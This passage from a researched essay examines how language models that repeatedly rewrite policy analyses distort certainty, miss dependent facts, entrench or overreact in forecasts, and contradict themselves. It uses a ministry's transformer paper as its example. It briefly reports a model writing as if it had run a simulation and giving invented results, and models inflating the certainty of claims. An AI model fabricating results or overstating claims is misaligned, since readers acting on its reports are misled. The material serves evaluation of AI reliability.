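Itemised updates account for 13.4 points of ACE's 17-point gain. They can also be cheaper, as on a financial labelling task where ACE spent 84% less on tokens than a system that rewrote its notes in full.

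But a list can preserve bad items as well as good ones. In the simulated apps, an agent could usually see whether its code had worked. On the financial task, when the system wasn't told which answers were right, its accuracy was 67.3% with notes and 70.7% without them. A strategy analyst is closer to this second case, since years may pass before anyone knows whether a recommendation was sound. Occasional bad items did less harm. When the researchers deliberately added harmful advice at every fifth step, ACE still scored 76.1%, compared with 78.3% without it.

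The scores measure how well agents performed tasks, not whether every note was true, so they are only indirect evidence about policy papers. Two later studies looked at text itself. *PatchWrite* (2026) restricts the model to a small range of lines in a scientific manuscript and accepts the edit only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. The researchers compared 16 drafts edited this way with versions in which the model had rewritten more text. Both kinds of edit fixed the original fault, but where the facts had to stay the same, readers preferred the small edit all 16 times. However, in a test where a language model proposed the edits, about 15% of those that passed the checks did not fully fix the fault.

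*Reviser* (2026) compared very small models that edit text in place with models of the same size that rewrite it. On sentences with biased wording, the larger editing model scored 68.7 for making the right changes and keeping the right words, and the rewriting model scored 57.2. Copying the sentences unchanged scored 69.1, so the editing model's advantage came mostly from leaving more of the text alone. The rewriting models were better at correcting grammar, where a mistake can affect several words.

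Small edits can also leave a document inconsistent, because a change to one fact may require changes elsewhere. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests this by changing a fact in a scientific manuscript and counting how many dependent statements a model also corrects. The five systems tested missed between about 30% and 85% of the hardest statements, which imply the fact without repeating it.

The transformer paper could easily contain such statements. If an update corrects the delivery time from 42 months to 24, a search for "42" finds the places that repeat the number but misses a warning that a city could wait more than three years for a replacement, or an argument against a cheaper plan because new transformers would arrive too late. If the paper had ten such passages, even the best system would probably leave about three of them unchanged.

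## How rewriting changes the stated certainty of a claim

Certainty distortion is a change in how certain a claim sounds, made by a rewrite that was meant to keep the meaning. For example, if "delivery may take two years" becomes "delivery will take two years", the number is the same and the citation still leads to the right page, but a ministry that relied on the new wording might spend money it would otherwise have kept. This kind of change is harder to spot than the lost payments and altered figures that DELEGATE-52 counts.

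### Why a lost "may" matters to a decision

Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on intelligence reports, describes an officer briefing others on aerial photographs. The officer states the length of a new runway as a fact, says the airfield is "almost certainly" military, and adds that it could possibly be turned into a strategic base. A government might plan around the second statement but only keep watch for the third. A rewrite that dropped the hedges would make all three sound equally certain.

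Editors removed hedges from a report on Iraq's weapons in October 2002. US intelligence agencies had written a classified estimate, and the CIA released a public version a week before lawmakers were to vote on the use of force, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* compares the two texts, drawing on a later Senate investigation. The classified text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents. The public version dropped "We assess that", which presented the judgment as fact. It also left out the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, and a note in which the Air Force's intelligence director disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's drones.

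Officials told the Senate committee's staff that they had cut "we assess" and "we judge" from the public version "purely for stylistic reasons", because it was meant to represent the whole government. Nobody can tell whether the original wording would have changed any votes, but the case shows that a seemingly stylistic edit can remove a warning readers need.

### How often models change certainty

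Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models do this. If c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change made by a rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Because c cannot be read directly from a text, a model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared the two texts. They were labelled Text A and Text B, and the model was not told which was the original. It chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", then compared the texts again in the opposite order. If it favoured a different text the second time, the pair counted as a tie.

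To check this judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs in the same way. They agreed only weakly with each other, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's answers correlated better with the group's average (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34). The model is therefore a fair substitute for one human annotator, but any single verdict could easily be wrong.

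The judge also reports some changes that may not exist. In a trial of an earlier version, it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, and it rated the rewrite as more certain in nine of those 13. Some of the measured distortion, and some of its tendency toward greater certainty, may therefore come from the judge.

Five models paraphrased 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences for a newspaper and the medical ones for patients. The table shows the share of rewrites that changed the claim's stated certainty.

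| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray report, paraphrased | X-ray report, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both scientific and medical sentences. Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific sentences and mostly lowered it on medical ones.

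The 75% figure includes many slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the judge found one text clearly more certain, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4% and 16%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The lower rates probably better reflect how often a reader would be misled, but even a 4% rate would affect eight claims in a 200-claim paper.

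Shortening a sentence often removes its hedges, but this explains only part of the increase in certainty. Several models still raised the certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences, compared with 75% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 changed slightly more than its smallest version did. These tests date from spring 2026, before GPT-6, so current models may differ.

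A self-updating analysis rewrites whole passages rather than single sentences. When the models paraphrased or summarised whole scientific abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. At those rates, rewriting a 200-claim paper would change the certainty of 30 to 50 claims, and most of them would become more certain. In full X-ray reports, however, the models changed the certainty of only 2–5% of the claims. The researchers have not yet checked their method for whole documents against human judgments.

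### From the first rewrite to the fifth

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly, producing five versions, and compared each version with the original. In scientific text, most of the change came with the first rewrite, and the rates then levelled off. In medical text, the share of sentences that had become more certain kept rising. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five.

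The wording of one sentence about tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "could be" to "may be present", and then to "are present". The first change barely affects the meaning, but the second presents a possible diagnosis as definite.

Inflation slowed after the first rewrite, as the damage did in DELEGATE-52. The first rewrite inflated a fifth of the sentences, and 40% were inflated after five, so each later rewrite inflated on average about 7% of those remaining. If every rewrite had inflated a fifth of the remaining sentences, the share after five would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

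Once a medical sentence had become more certain than its source, it rarely changed back, because the model was given only its own last version, which didn't show that a hedge was missing.

Belem and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that the two kinds of text differ because radiologists hedge more, which leaves later rewrites more hedging to weaken. The medical sentences had 4.8 hedging words per 100 words, and the scientific ones had 1.5. If they are right, forecasts and threat assessments, which also hedge heavily, may keep drifting with every update, more like the X-ray reports.

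### What instructions can do

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve the degree of certainty. Belem and colleagues added this instruction to the request, along with instructions to preserve the meaning and not to invent anything. The three instructions together cut the average distortion rate from 51% to 40% for scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news.

The third instruction mainly changed the direction of the errors. With it, models lowered certainty about as often as they raised it. That is an improvement, but errors in opposite directions do not cancel out when a decision depends on a single claim, such as one about delivery risk.

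A vaguer instruction can backfire. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for a related fault, drawing broader conclusions than the original text supports. For example, a summary might turn a past-tense result about the patients in a trial into a present-tense statement about patients in general. The ministry's transformer paper lost the mention of its survey of four manufacturers in the same way.

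In one test, only 20% of the medical abstracts drew such broad conclusions. DeepSeek's summaries did so in 46% of cases when it was asked only to summarise, and in 87% when it was also asked to avoid inaccuracies. Most of the models tested this way got worse with the added instruction, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, but the result is a good reason to test an instruction before relying on it.

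The two studies had different results for temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero cut the odds of an overly broad summary by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but increased certainty distortion in Belem and colleagues' study. The studies measured different faults and had only one model in common, so the ministry can't rely on either result to choose a safe setting.

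### Whether a checking model notices

If instructions can't prevent the changes, a second model might catch them. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested four models as checkers, using a form of the planted-error method in which one qualification was changed in each of 80 short passages. For example, one passage said a mineral sample contained "roughly" 1.5 percent water, and the altered version said "exactly" 1.5 percent.

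Each checker saw the original and judged two versions of the altered passage. In the first, only the planted words were different. In the second, a model had also reworded the surrounding prose but kept the altered sentence word for word. The checker had to decide whether each version preserved the original's meaning, which none did. The table shows how often the checkers wrongly said yes.

| Checker | Only the qualification changed | Surrounding prose also reworded | Reworded prose, with a checklist |
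|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Among passages with usable answers in both forms, rewording raised the false approval rate by 23 to 60 percentage points. Qwen and GLM caught nearly every change when it was the only one, so they could recognise the fault, but they often approved it when much else had changed too. This is another argument for small edits, which are easier to check and less likely to do damage.

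The checklist added a few sentences to the checker's instructions. The checker had to compare every factual statement, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and reject a passage if the certainty had changed, even if the gist was the same. The checklist cut false approvals on the same reworded passages by 24 to 76 points.

One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected this edit when it was the only change. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek approved it and explained that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" did not alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded passage and cited the change in frequency.

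DeepSeek had detected the change but classed it as unimportant. The original instruction was only to check whether the rewrite kept the meaning, and for many purposes a reader might agree that it did. In a policy paper the difference can be important, since "suppliers always deliver late" justifies a larger stockpile than "suppliers often deliver late". The checklist helped partly by specifying which standard to apply. But most explanations for false approvals did not mention the changed words, so some checkers may have missed them.

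The study is small. One annotator chose the 80 passages, one model did all the rewording, and none of the four checkers is among the strongest models available. The rewording also introduced unplanned faults. Kaliutau reports that a review of 24 reworded passages found another possible change of meaning in 20. This makes the false approvals look worse, because the checkers had more than one reason to reject. But the checklist may sometimes have worked by drawing attention to a fault other than the planted one.

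The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how many sound paraphrases the checklist would reject. The only acceptable passages in the test differed from the original by a heading, and GLM still rejected about a tenth of them when it used the checklist. A ministry could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the checklist on a few dozen rewrites that its own analysts had approved.

### People exaggerate too

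Human writers also change the stated certainty of claims when they rewrite them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research papers behind them and the news stories that followed (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, 2014). They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale. Near the bottom, drinking wine "is associated with" cancer. Higher steps say it "might increase" the risk, then "can increase" it, and the top step says it "increases" it.

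33% of the press releases on correlational research made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the press release exaggerated, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015 and found almost the same rates (82% and 16%).

These are correlations too, and some findings may tempt everyone who writes about them to exaggerate. But journalists do work from press releases, much as a self-updating analysis builds on its previous version.

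One of the original findings, that exaggerated advice in press releases was associated with exaggerated advice in the news, did not hold up. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the measure was flawed, since a writer may have good reason to word advice differently for a new audience. Recommendations in a strategy paper could be hard to audit for the same reason.

*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that people do not consistently rank "might", "linked to" and "associated with" by strength, but do see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger. When exaggeration is defined in roughly this way, the share of exaggerated press releases in 2011 falls from 33% to 19%. A checker could likewise ignore a swap between "might" and "linked to" and save reviewers' time for larger changes.

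Models seem to exaggerate more than people do. Belem and colleagues' judge found a change of certainty in 24% of news stories that people had written about the same scientific findings, compared with 44–75% for the models. The comparison is rough, because the journalists were not rewriting individual sentences and may have known more about the research.

People can also improve. The rate of overstated causal claims in press releases fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after Sumner and colleagues published their results, though the timing may be a coincidence. In a randomised trial with 312 press releases, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, suggested wording that matched the evidence. The effect on the news was small. 56% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the comparison group, partly because many press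 officers in that group were already writing carefully. The more careful releases got as much coverage as the others.

### One claim through four rewrites

An invented claim and its rewrites, based on the ministry's transformer paper, can show how such changes add up. Suppose the ministry's analysts interview the four manufacturers about a possible shortage of the steel used in transformer cores.

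| Version | Sentence | What the rewrite changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Two of the four manufacturers think a steel shortage might add roughly six months to delivery. | |
| First rewrite | Manufacturers think a steel shortage might add roughly six months to delivery. | Two companies have become the whole industry |
| Second rewrite | A steel shortage might add six months to delivery. | An opinion has lost its owners, and an estimate has become exact |
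| Third rewrite | A steel shortage would add six months to delivery. | The delay is now certain if there is a shortage |
| Fourth rewrite | The steel shortage will add six months to delivery. | The shortage itself is now a fact |

Suppose buying transformers early would cost an extra $10 million and prevent a delay costing $25 million. Buying early then makes sense if the chance of the delay is above 10/25, or 40%. A planner who read the original might put the chance at 20%, for an expected loss of $5 million, and decide to wait. A planner who read the third rewrite would still have to ask how likely a shortage was. The fourth rewrite presents the shortage as certain, so the expected loss looks like $25 million and the ministry buys early.

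Each rewrite could look like a stylistic edit. A program that checks for missing numbers and hedges could flag the loss of "two of the four", "roughly" and "might", but it would probably miss the change from "a steel shortage" to "the steel shortage", which is just as harmful.

Comparing the fourth rewrite with the original shows the full change in certainty. The checker therefore needs the original sentence, which Kaliutau recommends keeping beside the edited one wherever the strength of a claim matters. The checker also needs any newer evidence. If the steel mills have since announced a shortage and all four manufacturers now expect the delay, "will" may be the right word.

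## Forecasts that a language model keeps revising

A strategy paper can avoid some of the trouble with "may" and "will" by stating probabilities as numbers. If the ministry's transformer paper puts the chance of slow deliveries at 30%, a rewrite can't make slow deliveries sound certain without visibly changing the number. But a model that updates the paper will also revise its probabilities, and nobody can check the 30% against a survey. There are still ways to check a series of revised probabilities before anyone knows the outcome.

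### What honest updating requires

Suppose the paper gives a 30% chance that delivery will take more than 24 months at the end of next year. In a month, a large manufacturer will publish its order book. The analysts think the book is 80% likely to be full if deliveries are going to be that slow, and 40% likely to be full if they are not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says that a full book should raise the forecast to

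0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 46%

If the order book has room, the forecast should fall to 12.5%. By the analysts' figures, the book has a 52% chance of being full, so next month's forecast will average 0.52 × 46% + 0.48 × 12.5%. That comes to 30%, the same as today's forecast.

When analysts update a forecast honestly, today's forecast always equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. If the analysts expected tomorrow's forecast to be higher on average, they would already have a reason to raise today's.

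The property is about the average change, so small moves in one direction can still be common. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an export ban in the next ten months, spread evenly over them. If the first month passes without a ban, which is 99% likely, the forecast falls to about 9.1%. In the other 1% of cases, it jumps to 100%. The probability-weighted average is still 10%, so a forecast that falls a little every month may be honest.

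When old forecasts alone predict the average change, new evidence can't be the whole cause. Part of the change is then drift.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for language models. They fit a straight line to many pairs of beliefs:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + ε

Here b is the first probability, Δb is the change to the next one, and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The score is the slope, β₁, which is zero for an honest forecaster. A positive slope means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% gains, on average, five percentage points relative to one that starts at 30%. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move back toward the middle.

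Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoned step by step about three kinds of questions. A separate model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read each step and estimated how strongly the text supported the claim.

| Task | What the models judged | Average score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the betting market Polymarket | 0.037 |
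| Paper review | Whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews | 0.086 |
| Contested opinions | Views that people had posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView for others to challenge | 0.103 |

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. Telling the models to think critically barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. On the forecasting questions, having each model debate a copy of itself looked more effective, as none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

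Entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On forecasting questions, set-ups with no entrenchment did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 did worse.

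These models are now old. They also searched for no outside evidence while they reasoned, so the result applies best to updates where the search has found nothing and the model reconsiders its forecast anyway. Tao and colleagues' experiments on rereading already suggested leaving the text unchanged in that case.

The slope also doesn't detect a constant shift. If a model raised every probability by three points at every update, the slope would be zero, because the change would not depend on the starting point. An auditor should check the average change too.

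### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) test whether a forecaster's predictions move too much given how much there was to learn. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For an honest forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

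Suppose four successive versions of the transformer paper put the chance of slow deliveries at 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Then

movement = 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.09

uncertainty reduction = 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.03

The forecast moved back and forth, and the paper ended up less certain than it began. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 0.12.

This one path proves nothing, because correct forecasts can move more or less than their initial uncertainty on a single path. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the forecast goes to 50% and then to 0%, and the movement is 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the movement is only 1/16. Every forecast is correct in both cases, and the movement averages 3/16 over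 the four possible sequences, which equals the initial uncertainty.

A single path has to be extreme before it counts as evidence. An honest forecast that starts at 0.3 has an expected total movement of at most 0.21, so the chance that it moves by 4.2 or more, 20 times that, is at most 5%. Reaching 4.2 would take 105 swings of 20 points. There are tighter limits, but the movement across four versions of a paper won't come near them.

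Pooling many forecasts works better. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their test only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 34 paths like the ministry's. A paper with 20 separate forecasts near 30% should produce a total movement of about 4.2 once they have all resolved, so one paper could eventually supply enough data, though that may take years for long-range questions.

The algebra also shows what the test can't detect. If an update changes the forecast from p to p′, its excess movement is

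(2p − 1) × (p − p′)

The analysts know the first bracket before the evidence arrives, and the second averages zero under honest updating. On the ministry's path, the three updates contribute 0.08, 0 and 0.04. The middle update contributes 0 because it started from 50%. The test is good at detecting forecasts that keep returning to 50%, but it cannot detect any fault in an update that starts there.

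People fail this test too. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that movement in the forecasts exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. Some forecasters repeatedly moved too much across questions. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair nearly passed after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

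Frequent updating may make overreaction worse. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A system that checks the news every day will see mostly weak evidence.

### When noise looks like overreaction

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models planned laboratory experiments in rounds, for example choosing a solvent and a temperature for a chemical reaction, and saw the results of each round before choosing again. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

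Errors in such estimates bias both tests. For example, a forecaster might always believe 50% while a reader sometimes records 55% and sometimes 45%. The next reading will probably be lower after a 55% and higher after a 45%, so the forecaster seems to keep changing position even though their belief stays the same.

For a perfectly rational forecaster, the measured slope tends toward

−σ² / (V + σ²)

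where σ² is the variance of the reading errors and V is the variance of the true beliefs. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors one of 5, the slope comes out at about −0.06. An error of that size could hide the entrenchment He and colleagues found on forecasting questions.

Akke and colleagues checked this on a simulated agent that updated exactly by Bayes' rule. With noise added to its beliefs, the agent got a Martingale Score of −0.035 and would have looked over-reactive. They then replaced the ordinary slope with

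Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. This version relates each change to the reading before it, bₜ₋₁, whose error does not affect the change. With this version, the simulated agent scored 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that errors in successive readings are independent, so it would not correct for a reader who misjudged the same forecaster in the same way every time.

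The real models still overreacted after the correction in every dataset where the researchers could measure beliefs. Their beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. He and colleagues found entrenchment instead, which may be because their models, unlike Akke's, did not receive new data at each step. A self-updating analysis could have both faults, becoming entrenched when the search finds nothing and overreacting when it finds something. Noise pushes the slope down, and He and colleagues did not correct for it, so they may have underestimated the entrenchment.

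When a model writes its probability into a paper, readers don't have to infer its belief, but the number can still be noisy. Asked twice about the same evidence, a model might answer 45% and then 52%. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the movement at each update. Over 52 weekly updates that adds up to 0.26, which is more than the 0.25 of uncertainty in a forecast that starts at 50%, the most any forecast can start with.

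Augenblick and Rabin suggest that random error this large may be a fault to detect rather than a nuisance to remove. That seems right for a published forecast, because readers act on the number they see. The ministry could run the model ten times on the same evidence and publish the average. If the errors were independent, averaging would cut the added movement over a year to about 0.03.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

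A strategy paper usually contains several forecasts that depend on one another. For example, the transformer paper might give an 80% chance of a steel shortage and a 50% chance that a shortage would delay deliveries. Its summary would then correctly give a 40% chance of a shortage that delays deliveries. If an update lowers the chance of a shortage to 60% and changes nothing else, the summary will still say 40% when the correct figure is 30%.

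The mistake matters because, in the earlier example, buying early makes sense only if the chance of a delay is above 40%. At 40% buying early and waiting are equally good, and at 30% the ministry should wait.

You can't tell from the arithmetic alone which number is out of date. If new evidence had supported the 40%, one of the other two would be wrong. But the contradiction is visible immediately, years before anyone knows whether there was a shortage.

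In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed ten checks of this kind. They credit the idea to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, who had found that GPT-4 gave inconsistent forecasts even for an event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A set of forecasts fails a check if its contradiction is at least as large as that of giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed four of the checks.

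| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

Across the forecasters tested, failures on the last check correlated strongly with inaccurate forecasts (0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles). Some other checks had little or no relation to accuracy. The range of forecasters was small, and the correlations may only reflect that better models do better at everything.

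Forecasts can pass the checks and still be inaccurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the first two checks in the table, though it fails the last because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts did not become reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the news, and generated a group of logically related questions for each original question. They trained a smaller model to revise all the forecasts in a group together, using the forecasts and the reasoning for each.

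| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions of the kind "A implies B" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −53% |
| Mathematical adjustment to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's gain in accuracy shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. If a model finds a contradiction while updating the transformer paper, it should therefore go back to the evidence for each number before changing any of them. Yuan and colleagues' method handles only small groups of forecasts, and someone has to specify how the questions are related.

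Many contradictions seem to arise because the model answers related questions in separate conversations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for linked probabilities, first in separate chats and then in a single one. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, the answers from separate chats broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios.

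This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were highly consistent. Its checks compared probabilities for different outcomes of the same event, which a model can more easily handle together.

A self-updating paper is closer to the separate chats, since the model may revise one section in March and another in June. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of current beliefs between conversations. For the ministry, this record could be a table of every probability in the paper and the links between them. The model would read the table at each update, and ordinary code would check it afterwards.

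They also tested whether models can apply Bayes' rule when given all the necessary probabilities. Models without a reasoning mode did badly, but modern reasoning models came close to the exact answer on simple problems. On problems that needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well when it could run code. When it couldn't, it sometimes wrote as if it had run a simulation and reported invented results. A strategy paper that cites a simulation should therefore come with the code and its output.

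In strategy work, applying Bayes' rule is usually easier than choosing the probabilities to put into it. Nobody supplies the 80% and 40% for the manufacturer's order book, so the model has to estimate them. If its estimates are bad, it can mislead the ministry even when its arithmetic is correct.

### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as skilled people on individual questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, using a score that is negative when the bots do worse.

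| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points per question was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Choosing good bots also mattered. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

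A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

Some of that skill may come from market prices, which forecasters can see on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. *The Copier Line*, a critique from August 2026, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to a market will change its forecast whenever the market moves.

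A model could also look like a good updater by copying market prices. If those prices pass the movement test, as Betfair's nearly did, the model's forecasts would pass too. But the model would have no prices to copy when the ministry asked about transformer deliveries, unless someone had opened a market on them.

These scores also provide little evidence about how well bots revise their forecasts. Metaculus (2026) does not require bots to update their forecasts in its normal FutureEval tournaments, though it does in a smaller tournament called Market Pulse. A typical question from the spring season was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A bot can answer that once, without checking the answer against 20 others or against a forecast it made the month before.

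Because each question is scored separately, contradictory forecasts can score well. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a bot forecasts a 70% chance that it happens and a 40% chance that it doesn't. The bot's expected Brier score, averaged over the two questions, is 0.215, better than the 0.25 of a consistent bot that answers 50% to both. But a ministry that used the 70% in one chapter and the 40% in another could approve two plans that make no sense together. The wording around the numbers can also drift, and no forecasting tournament scores it.

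### A forecast with a public history

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, shows how people can document a changing forecast. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The group also publishes estimates of when AI will reach certain milestones and says it intends to revise them regularly.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median estimate for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

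The update gives the old date, the new date and the reasons for the change. The forecasters switched to a new version of a dataset from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. They also added results for three new models, and they now thought this length was doubling faster than every 5.5 months. A reader can separate the change of dataset from the evidence about new models.

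The AI Futures Project's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was late. It explains the delay and reports both slightly earlier dates and changes to the forecasting model, so readers can tell that the dates moved little even though the method changed.

A public record also helps to correct misunderstandings. After news articles discussed how the group's views had changed since *AI 2027*, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) set out their past estimates in order, showing gradual shifts. The confusion arises partly because a scenario needs a definite date, while a forecast is a range. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Anyone who takes the scenario's dates for the group's current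 forecast will misjudge how far that forecast has moved.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should make the forecast less uncertain. The reply was that "in expectation it should go down or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily go up. Augenblick and Rabin showed the same for probabilities, which must become more certain on average but not with every update.

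Median dates are a poor fit for the tests in this section. Unlike an average, a median can be expected to move in a particular direction even when the forecaster is honest. It would be better for every update to give the probability that the milestone arrives by the same fixed date, such as the end of 2028.

### Scoring every dated version

Once the outcome is known, the ministry should score every version of a forecast. The latest version will usually score best because it was based on the most evidence and made closest to the outcome, but it may have come too late to affect the decision.

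Suppose the four versions of the transformer paper appeared in January, April, July and October, each stayed current for three months, and deliveries turned out slow.

| Version | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 0.49 |
| April | 50% | 0.25 |
| July | 40% | 0.36 |
| October | 60% | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.315 |

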